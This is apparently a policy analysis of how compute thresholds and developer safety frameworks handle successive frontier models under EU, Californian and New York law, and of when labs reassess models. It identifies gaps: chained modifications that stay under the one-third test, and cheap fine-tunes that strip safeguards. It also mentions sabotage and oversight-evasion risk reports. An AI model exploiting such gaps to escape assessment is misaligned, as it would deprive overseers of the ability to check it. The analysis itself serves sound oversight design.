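Even a perfect compute total helps a reviewer only if it indicates what the model can do. Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure is the strongest evidence that it doesn't, since most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research.

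The disclosure is somewhat hard to compare with a legal limit. 机器之心 describes the figure as the compute of a single training run, and separately lists synthetic data and RL among the activities that still take enormous amounts of compute. If the figure leaves out RL attempts or synthetic data, some of these models could exceed 10^26 under the Commission's rules, and more could under Casper and colleagues' rules. Such a disclosure would be more useful if it itemised the compute.

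GPT-5 is a similar case to Anthropic's. It had a smaller pretraining run, and Transformer reports that it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. The run was smaller partly because of a chip shortage, which may be temporary, and Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Researchers had also found ways to get more performance from the same compute, and that isn't likely to reverse.

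Better algorithms steadily lower the compute that a given ability takes. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, an ability that takes C₀ today will take

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

after t years. With g = 3, a purely illustrative figure, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today takes 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and less than 10^25 after just over two. A limit that stays at 10^26 would soon miss models with the very ability that regulators wanted it to catch.

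The accounting rules leave out much of the compute behind these improvements. A developer finds better algorithms by running experiments, and the Commission excludes experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

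In this model, doubling research compute without adding labour speeds up progress by about 37%. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for growth in research compute, and concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute. Such rules would cover the experiments that a model's training total omits, but they would apply to a whole company and couldn't show which of its models needs a review.

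Regulators could also move the limit, but experts disagree about the direction. In 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU limit to 10^26 because they thought 10^25 would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, though a review of the limit was among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

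Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the American limit to 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than its rivals. The recommendation is more credible because it goes against the company's narrow interest.

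The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a limit. A regulator should raise the limit as the industry's training runs grow if it wants a short list of the largest training efforts, but lower it as algorithms improve if it wants to catch every model with a certain ability. Anthropic's disclosure weakens the case for the short list because the largest training efforts no longer reliably produce the most capable models. If the EU had raised its limit to 10^26 in 2025, it might have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026 and needed another way to find the frontier models among them.

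The case for using compute is mainly practical. Compute can be estimated early, and outsiders can in principle check it from chip use without seeing the developer's secrets. It also tracks spending, so a compute limit mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. Erben and colleagues concede that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, but they find that every other measure does worse on these requirements. They add that the compute limit doesn't have to be a perfect filter, since the Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

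These arguments still justify using compute to decide which models to examine first. A model trained with a total of 10^22 FLOP is very unlikely to be at the frontier unless it learned from a much stronger model, so regulators can usually ignore it. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably cover most frontier models, but also many harmless ones. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is now too high to be the only filter.

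The argument from early warning is weaker for a sequence of runs than for a single large one. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run that a model will exceed a limit. But they also note that continuous or multi-stage training makes it unclear what counts as "a training run". A developer can plan the compute of its next run quite accurately without knowing how many more will follow.

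Casper and colleagues recommend setting a cost limit alongside the compute limit. This would catch some of what a compute total misses. For example, a developer could stay below the compute limit by paying human experts to write data instead of using machine-generated data, which is cheaper but takes a lot of compute. The added expense could then put the developer over the cost limit, and the reverse substitution could put it over the compute limit. A cost limit wouldn't account for gains in efficiency, because better algorithms reduce cost as well as compute. Willison (2025) records Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

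Once a model is over the limit, cumulative compute no longer helps a reviewer choose which later versions to test. The developer in the example is well over the EU's limit of 10^25 FLOP after run 1, and runs 2, 3 and 4 raise the total by 75% without crossing another limit. Run 3 might teach the model something dangerous, but its 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would look much like the 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary pretraining before it.

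## When does the law treat a modified model as new?

Whether a modified model counts as new depends on the jurisdiction and on who modified it. In the EU, a model never becomes new when its own developer keeps training it, but it can when another company does. California and New York instead add up the compute used to train and modify the model, and they require a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model.

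### The provider's own later training

The European Commission treats a general-purpose model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run that builds its general capabilities. Anything the provider then does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, both before and after release. The Commission chose this broad rule because developers distil, compress and merge models in ways that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

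A single "model" can therefore include versions with very different abilities. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI guesses, the two count as one model under the Commission's reading, even though o1 scored more than 15 points higher on a capability index.

The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk continuously, with more thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions. But later runs don't create a new model, so none of them automatically requires a full assessment. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, has more detailed rules on repeat testing.

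Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". On a plain reading, a developer could release a much stronger version of a 2024 model in late 2026 and still not have to comply until August 2027.

### When another company becomes responsible

The Commission calls a company that modifies another company's model a downstream modifier. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test for such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

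The test is relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would be stricter for larger models. In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to meet the test and described it as "primarily forward-looking".

Sometimes the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it. It then uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead:

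| Original model | Legal threshold (FLOP) | Fallback limit for the modification (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | 10^25 | about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Any other general-purpose model | 10^23 | about 3.3 × 10^22 |

It isn't always clear who modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The Commission decides these cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, many customers' fine-tunes would be part of the lifecycle of the original provider's model.

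A modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties if the original model posed no systemic risk. It must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model did pose systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. That implies the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its assessment.

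### When a provider must notify the AI Office

A provider must notify the Commission, which acts through its AI Office, within two weeks of a model's cumulative compute passing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. A downstream modifier must also notify the Commission if it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. The notification includes the estimated compute to two significant figures and an explanation of how it was estimated.

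The provider can argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced despite its compute. It can support this with benchmark results or forecasts, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. A later RL run that raised the model's scores far above those in the original argument would presumably count as such a change.

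The guidelines contain no similar trigger for a model already classified as posing systemic risk. The provider's continuing duty to assess risk covers later training runs, and the provider doesn't have to notify the Commission of each one.

### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the duties on general-purpose models still apply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The one-third test is in the Commission's guidelines, not in the Act, and none of the 11 changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI* affects it. The Commission can revise the guidelines without new legislation.

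The amendments do strengthen enforcement. According to the same list, the AI Office can now impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Office also has sole oversight of AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, built the underlying model.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026. This is probably an error rather than a sign of a revised version, since the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025.

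### Three later runs under the EU rules

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and three later runs use 25%, 30% and 20% as much. Cumulative compute rises to 7.5, then 9.3, then 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP, passing 10^25 on the last run.

If the original company does all three runs, the one-third test is irrelevant because it is still the same model. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the third run will take total training compute past 10^25 FLOP.

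If one other company does all three runs, the result depends on whether they count together. Each run uses less than a third of the original compute, but together they use 75%, and the total passes a third during the second run. The guidelines refer only to the compute used for "the modification" and don't specify whether successive modifications add up. Adding them seems the better reading when the company releases only the final version, because it has made one modification in three steps. The answer is less clear if the company releases a version after each run.

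If three other companies do one run each, none becomes a provider under the indicative test. It makes no difference whether "the original model" means the first model in the chain or the one each company received. On the second reading the shares are even smaller, because the amount each run is compared with keeps growing:

| Company | Run as a share of the first model's compute | Run as a share of the received model's compute |
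|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 24% |
| C | 20% | 13% |

The final model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total, but nobody has to notify the Commission because the original company's version is still at 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the three modifiers are not providers.

On the second reading there is no upper limit to this growth. If each of n companies adds just under a third of the compute behind the model it receives, the total approaches

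C(n) = C₀ × (4/3)^n

where C₀ is the compute of the first model. Five companies could multiply the compute by about 4.2 without any of them becoming a provider. In the example, two would be enough to take the model past 10^25.

The result reverses if the three companies neither know the original compute nor can estimate it. Each then compares its run with a fallback figure of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because the first model was below the systemic-risk threshold. The smallest run is about 36 times that, so all three companies become providers. A developer that publishes its compute therefore relieves its customers of duties they would otherwise have, which rewards openness but leaves fewer companies responsible for the model.

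The Commission has ways to close the gap. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could find that a smaller modification changed the model significantly. If the companies were working as a consortium, its coordinator would usually be the provider. The Commission's power to designate a model as posing systemic risk helps less, because the resulting duties fall on the provider and the Commission would still have to decide which company that is.

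### What California and New York count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's law uses the same definition (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Neither definition has counting rules as detailed as the Commission's.

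Both laws impose duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute on it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

By the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, a frontier developer must publish:

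- the release date, supported languages and types of output;
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use;
- its website and a way for people to contact it.

A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its safety framework.

Neither statute defines "substantially modified". A large frontier developer must explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. If it compared each version only with the previous one, a series of small improvements could go unreported, as in the example of four versions with rising index scores. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its own framework and up to $3 million for later ones.

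The duty to publish also depends on making the model available to a third party. A version that stays inside the company needs no public report, however much it has changed. Large developers must still send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, normally every three months.

If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations, as Kaplan reported, Anthropic probably had no duty under SB 53 to publish reports on those models. This is uncertain because Kaplan's figures may leave out some of the later training that the statute includes. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of a larger model.

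### Are the state laws still in force?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026), and its definitions appear to stand as enacted. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that it was still California's main law on frontier developers in mid-November. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

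On 18 November California also published wide-ranging recommendations for new safety legislation. These include continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Meanwhile, the US Justice Department has a task force aimed at state AI laws, including California's, and Congress is considering federal bills.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, but the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, as well as any model distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed the cost condition and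 the distillation rule. The amended law therefore covers cheaper models above the compute limit, but not small models distilled from frontier models.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Developers of covered models would also have had duties for smaller derivatives of their models. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

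### When no single company crosses the line

If every run is ten times as large, pretraining takes 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and the final total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, so the example can also show how the state laws apply to the three later runs.

| Who does the three later runs | EU (limit of 10^25) | California and New York (limit of 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| The original company | It remains the provider and must notify the Commission | It becomes a frontier developer |
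| One other company | It becomes a provider if its runs count together | It has used 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is not a frontier developer |
| Three other companies | None becomes a provider under the one-third test | None becomes a frontier developer |

When one other company does all the later training, a model can count as a frontier model under the state laws even though neither company counts as a frontier developer. This happens when the original run and the later training together exceed 10^26 operations but neither company has used that much compute itself. If three companies modify the model, it is unclear whether it counts as a frontier model, because the definition refers to later training that "the developer" applies and may exclude the other modifiers' runs.

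New York's law partly addresses this problem by defining a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If the original company and the three modifiers had planned the work together, the state could treat them as one developer with a combined total of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. California's definitions include no such clause. New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it when ownership of the model changes, which would help the state follow a model that is sold. But the "acting in concert" clause wouldn't cover independent companies that each download an open model and improve it.

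The original developer has some responsibility for what others do with its model. In the EU, if the model poses systemic risk, the provider's risk assessment should account for foreseeable modifications. In California and New York, "deploying" a frontier model includes making it available for others to modify, so a large developer's assessment of deployment risks should arguably consider modification too. But New York also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a particular harm. These provisions also don't help if the original model was below the limit and its developer owed no assessment. The gap is therefore widest when a capable model starts just under the limit and several companies improve it in turn.

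### Small modifications with large effects

Compute is a poor test of whether a modification matters. The s1 fine-tune doubled its base model's mathematics score, and a third of that model's pretraining compute would have been about 47,000 times what the fine-tune used. Removing safeguards can also take very little compute, because the developer only has to stop the model refusing, not teach it anything new about weapons or hacking.

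In principle, the EU rules can cover such cases. The European Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's capabilities or systemic risk, and a fine-tune that removed a dangerous model's refusals could do that with almost no compute. But the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, and adds that most fine-tuning will create no provider duties. A small company relying on the FAQ would reasonably conclude that it had no such duties. The Commission could take a stricter view in a serious case, but probably only after the modified model was already in use.

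Under the state laws, who did the fine-tuning matters more. A frontier developer that weakens the safeguards of its own released model may have to publish a new report if the change counts as substantial under its framework. A small outside company that makes the same change has no such duty, because it has used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

A compute test can also be too strict. A company might use more than a third of the original compute to teach a model several minority languages and become a provider with systemic-risk duties, even if the training made the model no more dangerous. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) defends thresholds as a way to keep regulation narrow and proportionate, but warns that fixed numbers are especially likely to become obsolete. Updating the numbers would help thresholds keep pace with larger training runs and better algorithms.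 It wouldn't help with fine-tunes that remove safeguards, because a limit low enough to catch them would also catch almost every harmless fine-tune.

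## When do developers test again, and against which earlier model?

Developers' own frameworks rely less on compute than the law does. Anthropic now reassesses its models mainly on a regular schedule, Google DeepMind does so when a version has become materially more capable, and OpenAI tests before each release that its framework covers. A rule triggered by a gain in capability also needs an earlier model to measure the gain against, and if that model is the wrong one, the rule may never trigger an assessment.

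### Gains of 3 against a trigger of 4

Suppose a developer must fully assess any model that has gained at least 4 points on a capability index. The developer has just assessed a model that scores 140, and each later release scores 3 points more than the one before.

| Release | Score | Gain on previous release | Gain on last fully assessed model | Gain on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
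| 1 | 143 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 146 | 3 | 6 (assess) | 6 (assess) |
| 3 | 149 | 3 | 3 | 9 (assess) |
| 4 | 152 | 3 | 6 (assess) | 12 (assess) |

If the developer compares each release with the previous one, the rule never triggers a full assessment. By release 8, the model would be 24 points above the last fully assessed model, a slightly larger gap than the one between GPT-4o and o3. If the developer instead compares each release with the last fully assessed model, the rule triggers a full assessment at release 2, which becomes the new point of comparison, and another at release 4. If the developer always compares with the original model, the rule triggers a full assessment of every release from the second onwards.

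More generally, suppose every release gains g points and a gain of T points triggers a full assessment. Comparing each release with the previous one triggers an assessment only if g is at least T. Comparing it with the last fully assessed model triggers one every T/g releases, rounded up, so splitting the same improvement into smaller releases doesn't help a developer avoid assessment. With gains of 1 point, the rule would still trigger an assessment after 4 points, at every fourth release. Errors in the scores could move an assessment forward or back by a release or so.

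### Which comparison each developer uses

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company carries out a full assessment, called a critical capability assessment, before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. A later version needs another one if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google DeepMind also believes that the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

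To check the first condition, staff compare checkpoints from the end of a post-training run with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment. They look at general benchmark scores and at facts such as the model's size and origin. In the example, this is the comparison that triggers a new assessment at release 2. In principle, it also covers fine-tunes.

Release 2 still might not get a full assessment. The framework doesn't define "material" numerically, and staff may first run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is below the thresholds. If they decide that 6 points is acceptable, they continue to compare new releases with the old checkpoint. Release 3 is then 9 points above it, so the case for a full assessment gets stronger with every version.

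Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds, to warn it if a model might reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment. If capability rises by v points a year and assessments are t years apart, the alert has to be at least v × t points below the threshold. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for the frontier since late 2024, a six-month gap between assessments would require a margin of 7 points. Real capability thresholds don't correspond neatly to index scores, so this only illustrates the trade-off between testing often and leaving a wide margin.

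These rules cover internal versions less thoroughly, because both the first and repeat assessments depend on external deployment. Google DeepMind does require safeguards for high-risk internal use once a model crosses one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It may skip the assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers.

OpenAI compares its models with fixed levels of performance instead of with an earlier model. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines scalable tests, which are quick enough for frequent releases, with periodic "deeper dives" that check whether the quick tests are still valid. OpenAI adopted this approach because reasoning methods let it improve models with less training, and so release them more often. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, staff compare the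 results of the quick tests with levels set in advance before each deployment. A low score can help show that a model hasn't crossed a capability threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI also considers evidence such as expert red-teaming and expensive outside evaluations.

Fixed levels work well when models improve in small steps. If OpenAI's tests flagged any model equivalent to 150 on the index, they would flag release 4 regardless of how many runs had produced it. But this works only if OpenAI tests every version that matters. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that meet compute-based legal definitions. It covers internal deployments only in some cases, for risks that involve a model evading oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, and it requires safeguards during development for models that reach its highest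 capability level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and may analyse similar models together. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, describing the new model and its test results, but doesn't publish a Risk Report each time.

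Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. System cards count as public analyses. If the system card for release 1 covers these risks, Anthropic can compare release 2 with release 1 and find a gain of 3 points instead of 6. Under this rule, a company that publishes such a card with every release therefore compares each model with the previous one. This is a concern because system cards may not contain a full assessment, and Anthropic aims for more thorough work in its Risk Reports.

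The schedule for Risk Reports limits how far this can go. A model released just after one report's cut-off date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, with up to 30 days until that report comes out and six months until the next. At 14 points a year, the frontier would move about 8 points in that time.

Anthropic's policy has no separate rule for fine-tunes or minor updates, so they get their own analysis only if they make a model significantly more capable. For internal models, a Risk Report must cover any that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model's risks significantly exceed all those already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30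 days of that conclusion. A slow judgement therefore delays the analysis, even if employees are already using the model.

### Anthropic's earlier rule

In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a more exact rule, which required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute counts gains in algorithmic efficiency as extra compute. For example, tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency increases effective compute ninefold.

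The word "accumulated" mattered because it let small improvements add up between assessments. The compute part of the rule would rarely have caught them on its own. In the earlier example of four runs, the three later ones multiply total compute by only 1.75, so the developer's algorithms would also have to become about 2.3 times as efficient for effective compute to quadruple. For a sequence like this, the six-month deadline would probably come first.

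The interval had previously been three months. On the page that records changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished its tests three days late. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answered. The company concluded that the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality. It also dropped a requirement to show a sixfold safety buffer in compute, because it couldn't predict capabilities confidently enough with its methods to establish one.

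Anthropic replaced the 2024 rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it explains in its Risk Reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

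The change partly helps with reviewing a sequence of models, because Risk Reports cover every public model and the riskiest internal ones, so a version can't be left out indefinitely just because it was a small step. But "significantly more capable" is a vaguer trigger than a fourfold increase, so an outsider would find it harder to show that Anthropic had missed it.

### Trigger points in the EU's Code of Practice

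The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, combines lighter tests with full assessments. A provider that signs the Code must choose trigger points for the lighter tests in advance, and describe and justify them in its safety framework. It can base these points on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, the computation available to the model in use, or the tools and permissions it gives the model. The lighter tests may be fully automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation. If the results are worrying, the provider must test more broadly or deeply, or repeat the full assessment.

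METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that shows how a developer might fill in these rules. In it, the developer runs lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute and after each post-training phase. The developer also tests before giving new teams access to the model, giving it new tools, or using it for significant internal operations. METR doesn't present these choices as its own recommendations, and it leaves a blank for the developer to justify them.

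In the four-run example, the RL run and the final fine-tune would each trigger a lighter test under METR's template. Run 2 might not, because it is continued pretraining and increases total compute by only a quarter. A developer using this template would benefit from adding a trigger for the end of any training run, whatever the run is called.

The Code requires a full assessment before a provider first places a model on the market, and another whenever the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Those grounds can include further post-training, better tools, more computation when running the model, or new test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the provider changed the model deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office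 an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will be on the market within a month.

The comparison here is with the case the provider made in its last report, so small changes since then count together. The provider must also list foreseeable conditions under which that case would no longer hold. One of these could be a gain of 4 index points, which would replace a vague duty with the rule that is triggered at release 2.

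Two provisions make this less strict. First, a provider can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so the full assessment of a tenth version might rest partly on a laboratory study of the first. This saves a lot of money and is sensible for a risk that hasn't changed, but a reviewer needs to know which model each piece of evidence comes from. Second, the AI Office can let a provider that is acting in good faith submit its report up to 15 business days late, as long as an interim report arrives on time. When versions come out a few weeks apart, the complete report on one may arrive shortly before the next is released.

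### Models that are "similarly safe"

The Code has lighter requirements for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, much like the relative assessments the Frontier Model Forum describes. A provider can skip the six-monthly updates if the model is similarly safe for every risk the provider has identified. If the model is similarly safe for a particular risk, the provider also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to monitor that risk after release.

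To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher than the earlier model on quick benchmarks of both general and risk-specific abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The Code lets the provider disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but requires a safety margin for uncertainty.

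The clause works best for a cheaper model released alongside a stronger one. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at the same time. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can apply similar safeguards to the other two and rely partly on the work already done.

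The lighter requirements are much less useful when every version improves. A provider could perhaps argue that release 1, with a gain of 3 points, poses no materially greater risk than the original model. But it couldn't compare release 2 with release 1. The model used for comparison must either have completed the full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. Release 1 meets neither condition if it relied on the lighter requirements, so the provider has to compare release 2 with the original model and explain a gain of 6 points.

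One weakness of the Code is that older models qualify as references without an assessment. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were both on the market early enough to qualify, so their developers could use them as references unless they had other grounds to think the risks unacceptable. The first in a series of comparisons may therefore rest on whatever testing the developer happened to do in early 2025, although this can't lead to drift, because the references never get any stronger. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it had skipped.

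### When a developer can't rule a threshold out

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it acknowledged in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted.

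Anthropic therefore did work that its policy didn't strictly require. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. On 10 February it published one for Opus 4.6. This comparison was the strictest in the example. Because it was always with Opus 4.5, Anthropic couldn't skip a report just because a model was only slightly better than its predecessor. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, the rewritten policy introduced Risk Reports for all of Anthropic's public models.

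According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has responded to the same kind of doubt by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also regards the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting and tools may bring out more.

OpenAI's approach makes later versions easier to review. Once a model has the safeguards for a threshold, testers don't need to keep checking whether the next version has crossed it, as long as the safeguards stay in place and still work on a stronger model. They can concentrate on the next threshold up. However, legitimate users may face restrictions a few versions too early. Anthropic's approach with Opus 4.6 avoids this problem, but the company has to make a harder judgement at every release.

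### Time, compute, measured gain or every release

No single trigger is cheap, quick and complete.

| Trigger | Cost | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the last assessment | Predictable | Up to the full interval | A large gain soon after an assessment |
| Rise in compute | Very low | None, since the developer can estimate it before training | Small fine-tunes and distillation |
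| Measured gain | Quick tests of each version, plus full assessments when needed | The time the quick tests take | Narrow abilities outside the quick tests |
| Every release | Very high if each assessment is full | Each release waits for its assessment | Versions that stay inside the company |

Compute is the only one of these that gives a warning before training starts, but a rule based on a fourfold increase would not have triggered a new test for the s1 fine-tune.

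A fixed testing schedule doesn't depend on any measurement, and outsiders can easily check whether the developer kept to it. It also leads to new tests when the weights haven't changed but users have found better prompts or testers have developed better methods. On its own, it is too slow for a developer that releases new versions every few weeks.

The most direct way to deal with small steps that add up is to test again when a model shows a measured gain over the last fully assessed model. Measuring that gain takes risk-specific tests as well as a general index, because the index could miss a narrow gain. The Code already requires both kinds of benchmark before a provider can call a model similarly safe, and the same benchmarks would work as a trigger for testing again.

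The effort of testing limits how sensitive that trigger can be. At 14 points a year, a developer keeping pace with the frontier would gain 4 points about every three and a half months. That is barely longer than the three-month interval Anthropic abandoned in 2024 because it made the tests worse. A 7-point trigger would bring the interval back to six months, but the developer could then release a model almost 7 points above anything it had fully assessed. Faster tests would make the 4-point trigger more practical, as would reusing evidence for risks that haven't changed.

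OpenAI can test every covered release because most of the tests are quick. This removes the need to guess which version matters, but it can't replace occasional deeper testing, as OpenAI recognises by planning "deeper dives". Developers would cover most of the gaps by running quick tests on each version and a full assessment after a set gain over the last fully assessed model, or after six months at the latest. The Code comes closest to this combination, but it lets each provider decide how large a gain is material.

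## Can one number track a sequence of models?

A developer that runs a full assessment whenever its models improve by a set amount needs a way to measure that improvement. OpenAI's Pachocki favours pretraining loss, which a developer can measure before any post-training. Anthropic's Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but wants limits based on several measures, including a capability index that scores the finished model.

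### Pretraining loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To measure loss, the developer runs the base model over text it didn't see in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it after reading the earlier ones. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss is their average, 1.07. Perplexity is e^L, here about 2.9, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, hence its other name, log-perplexity.

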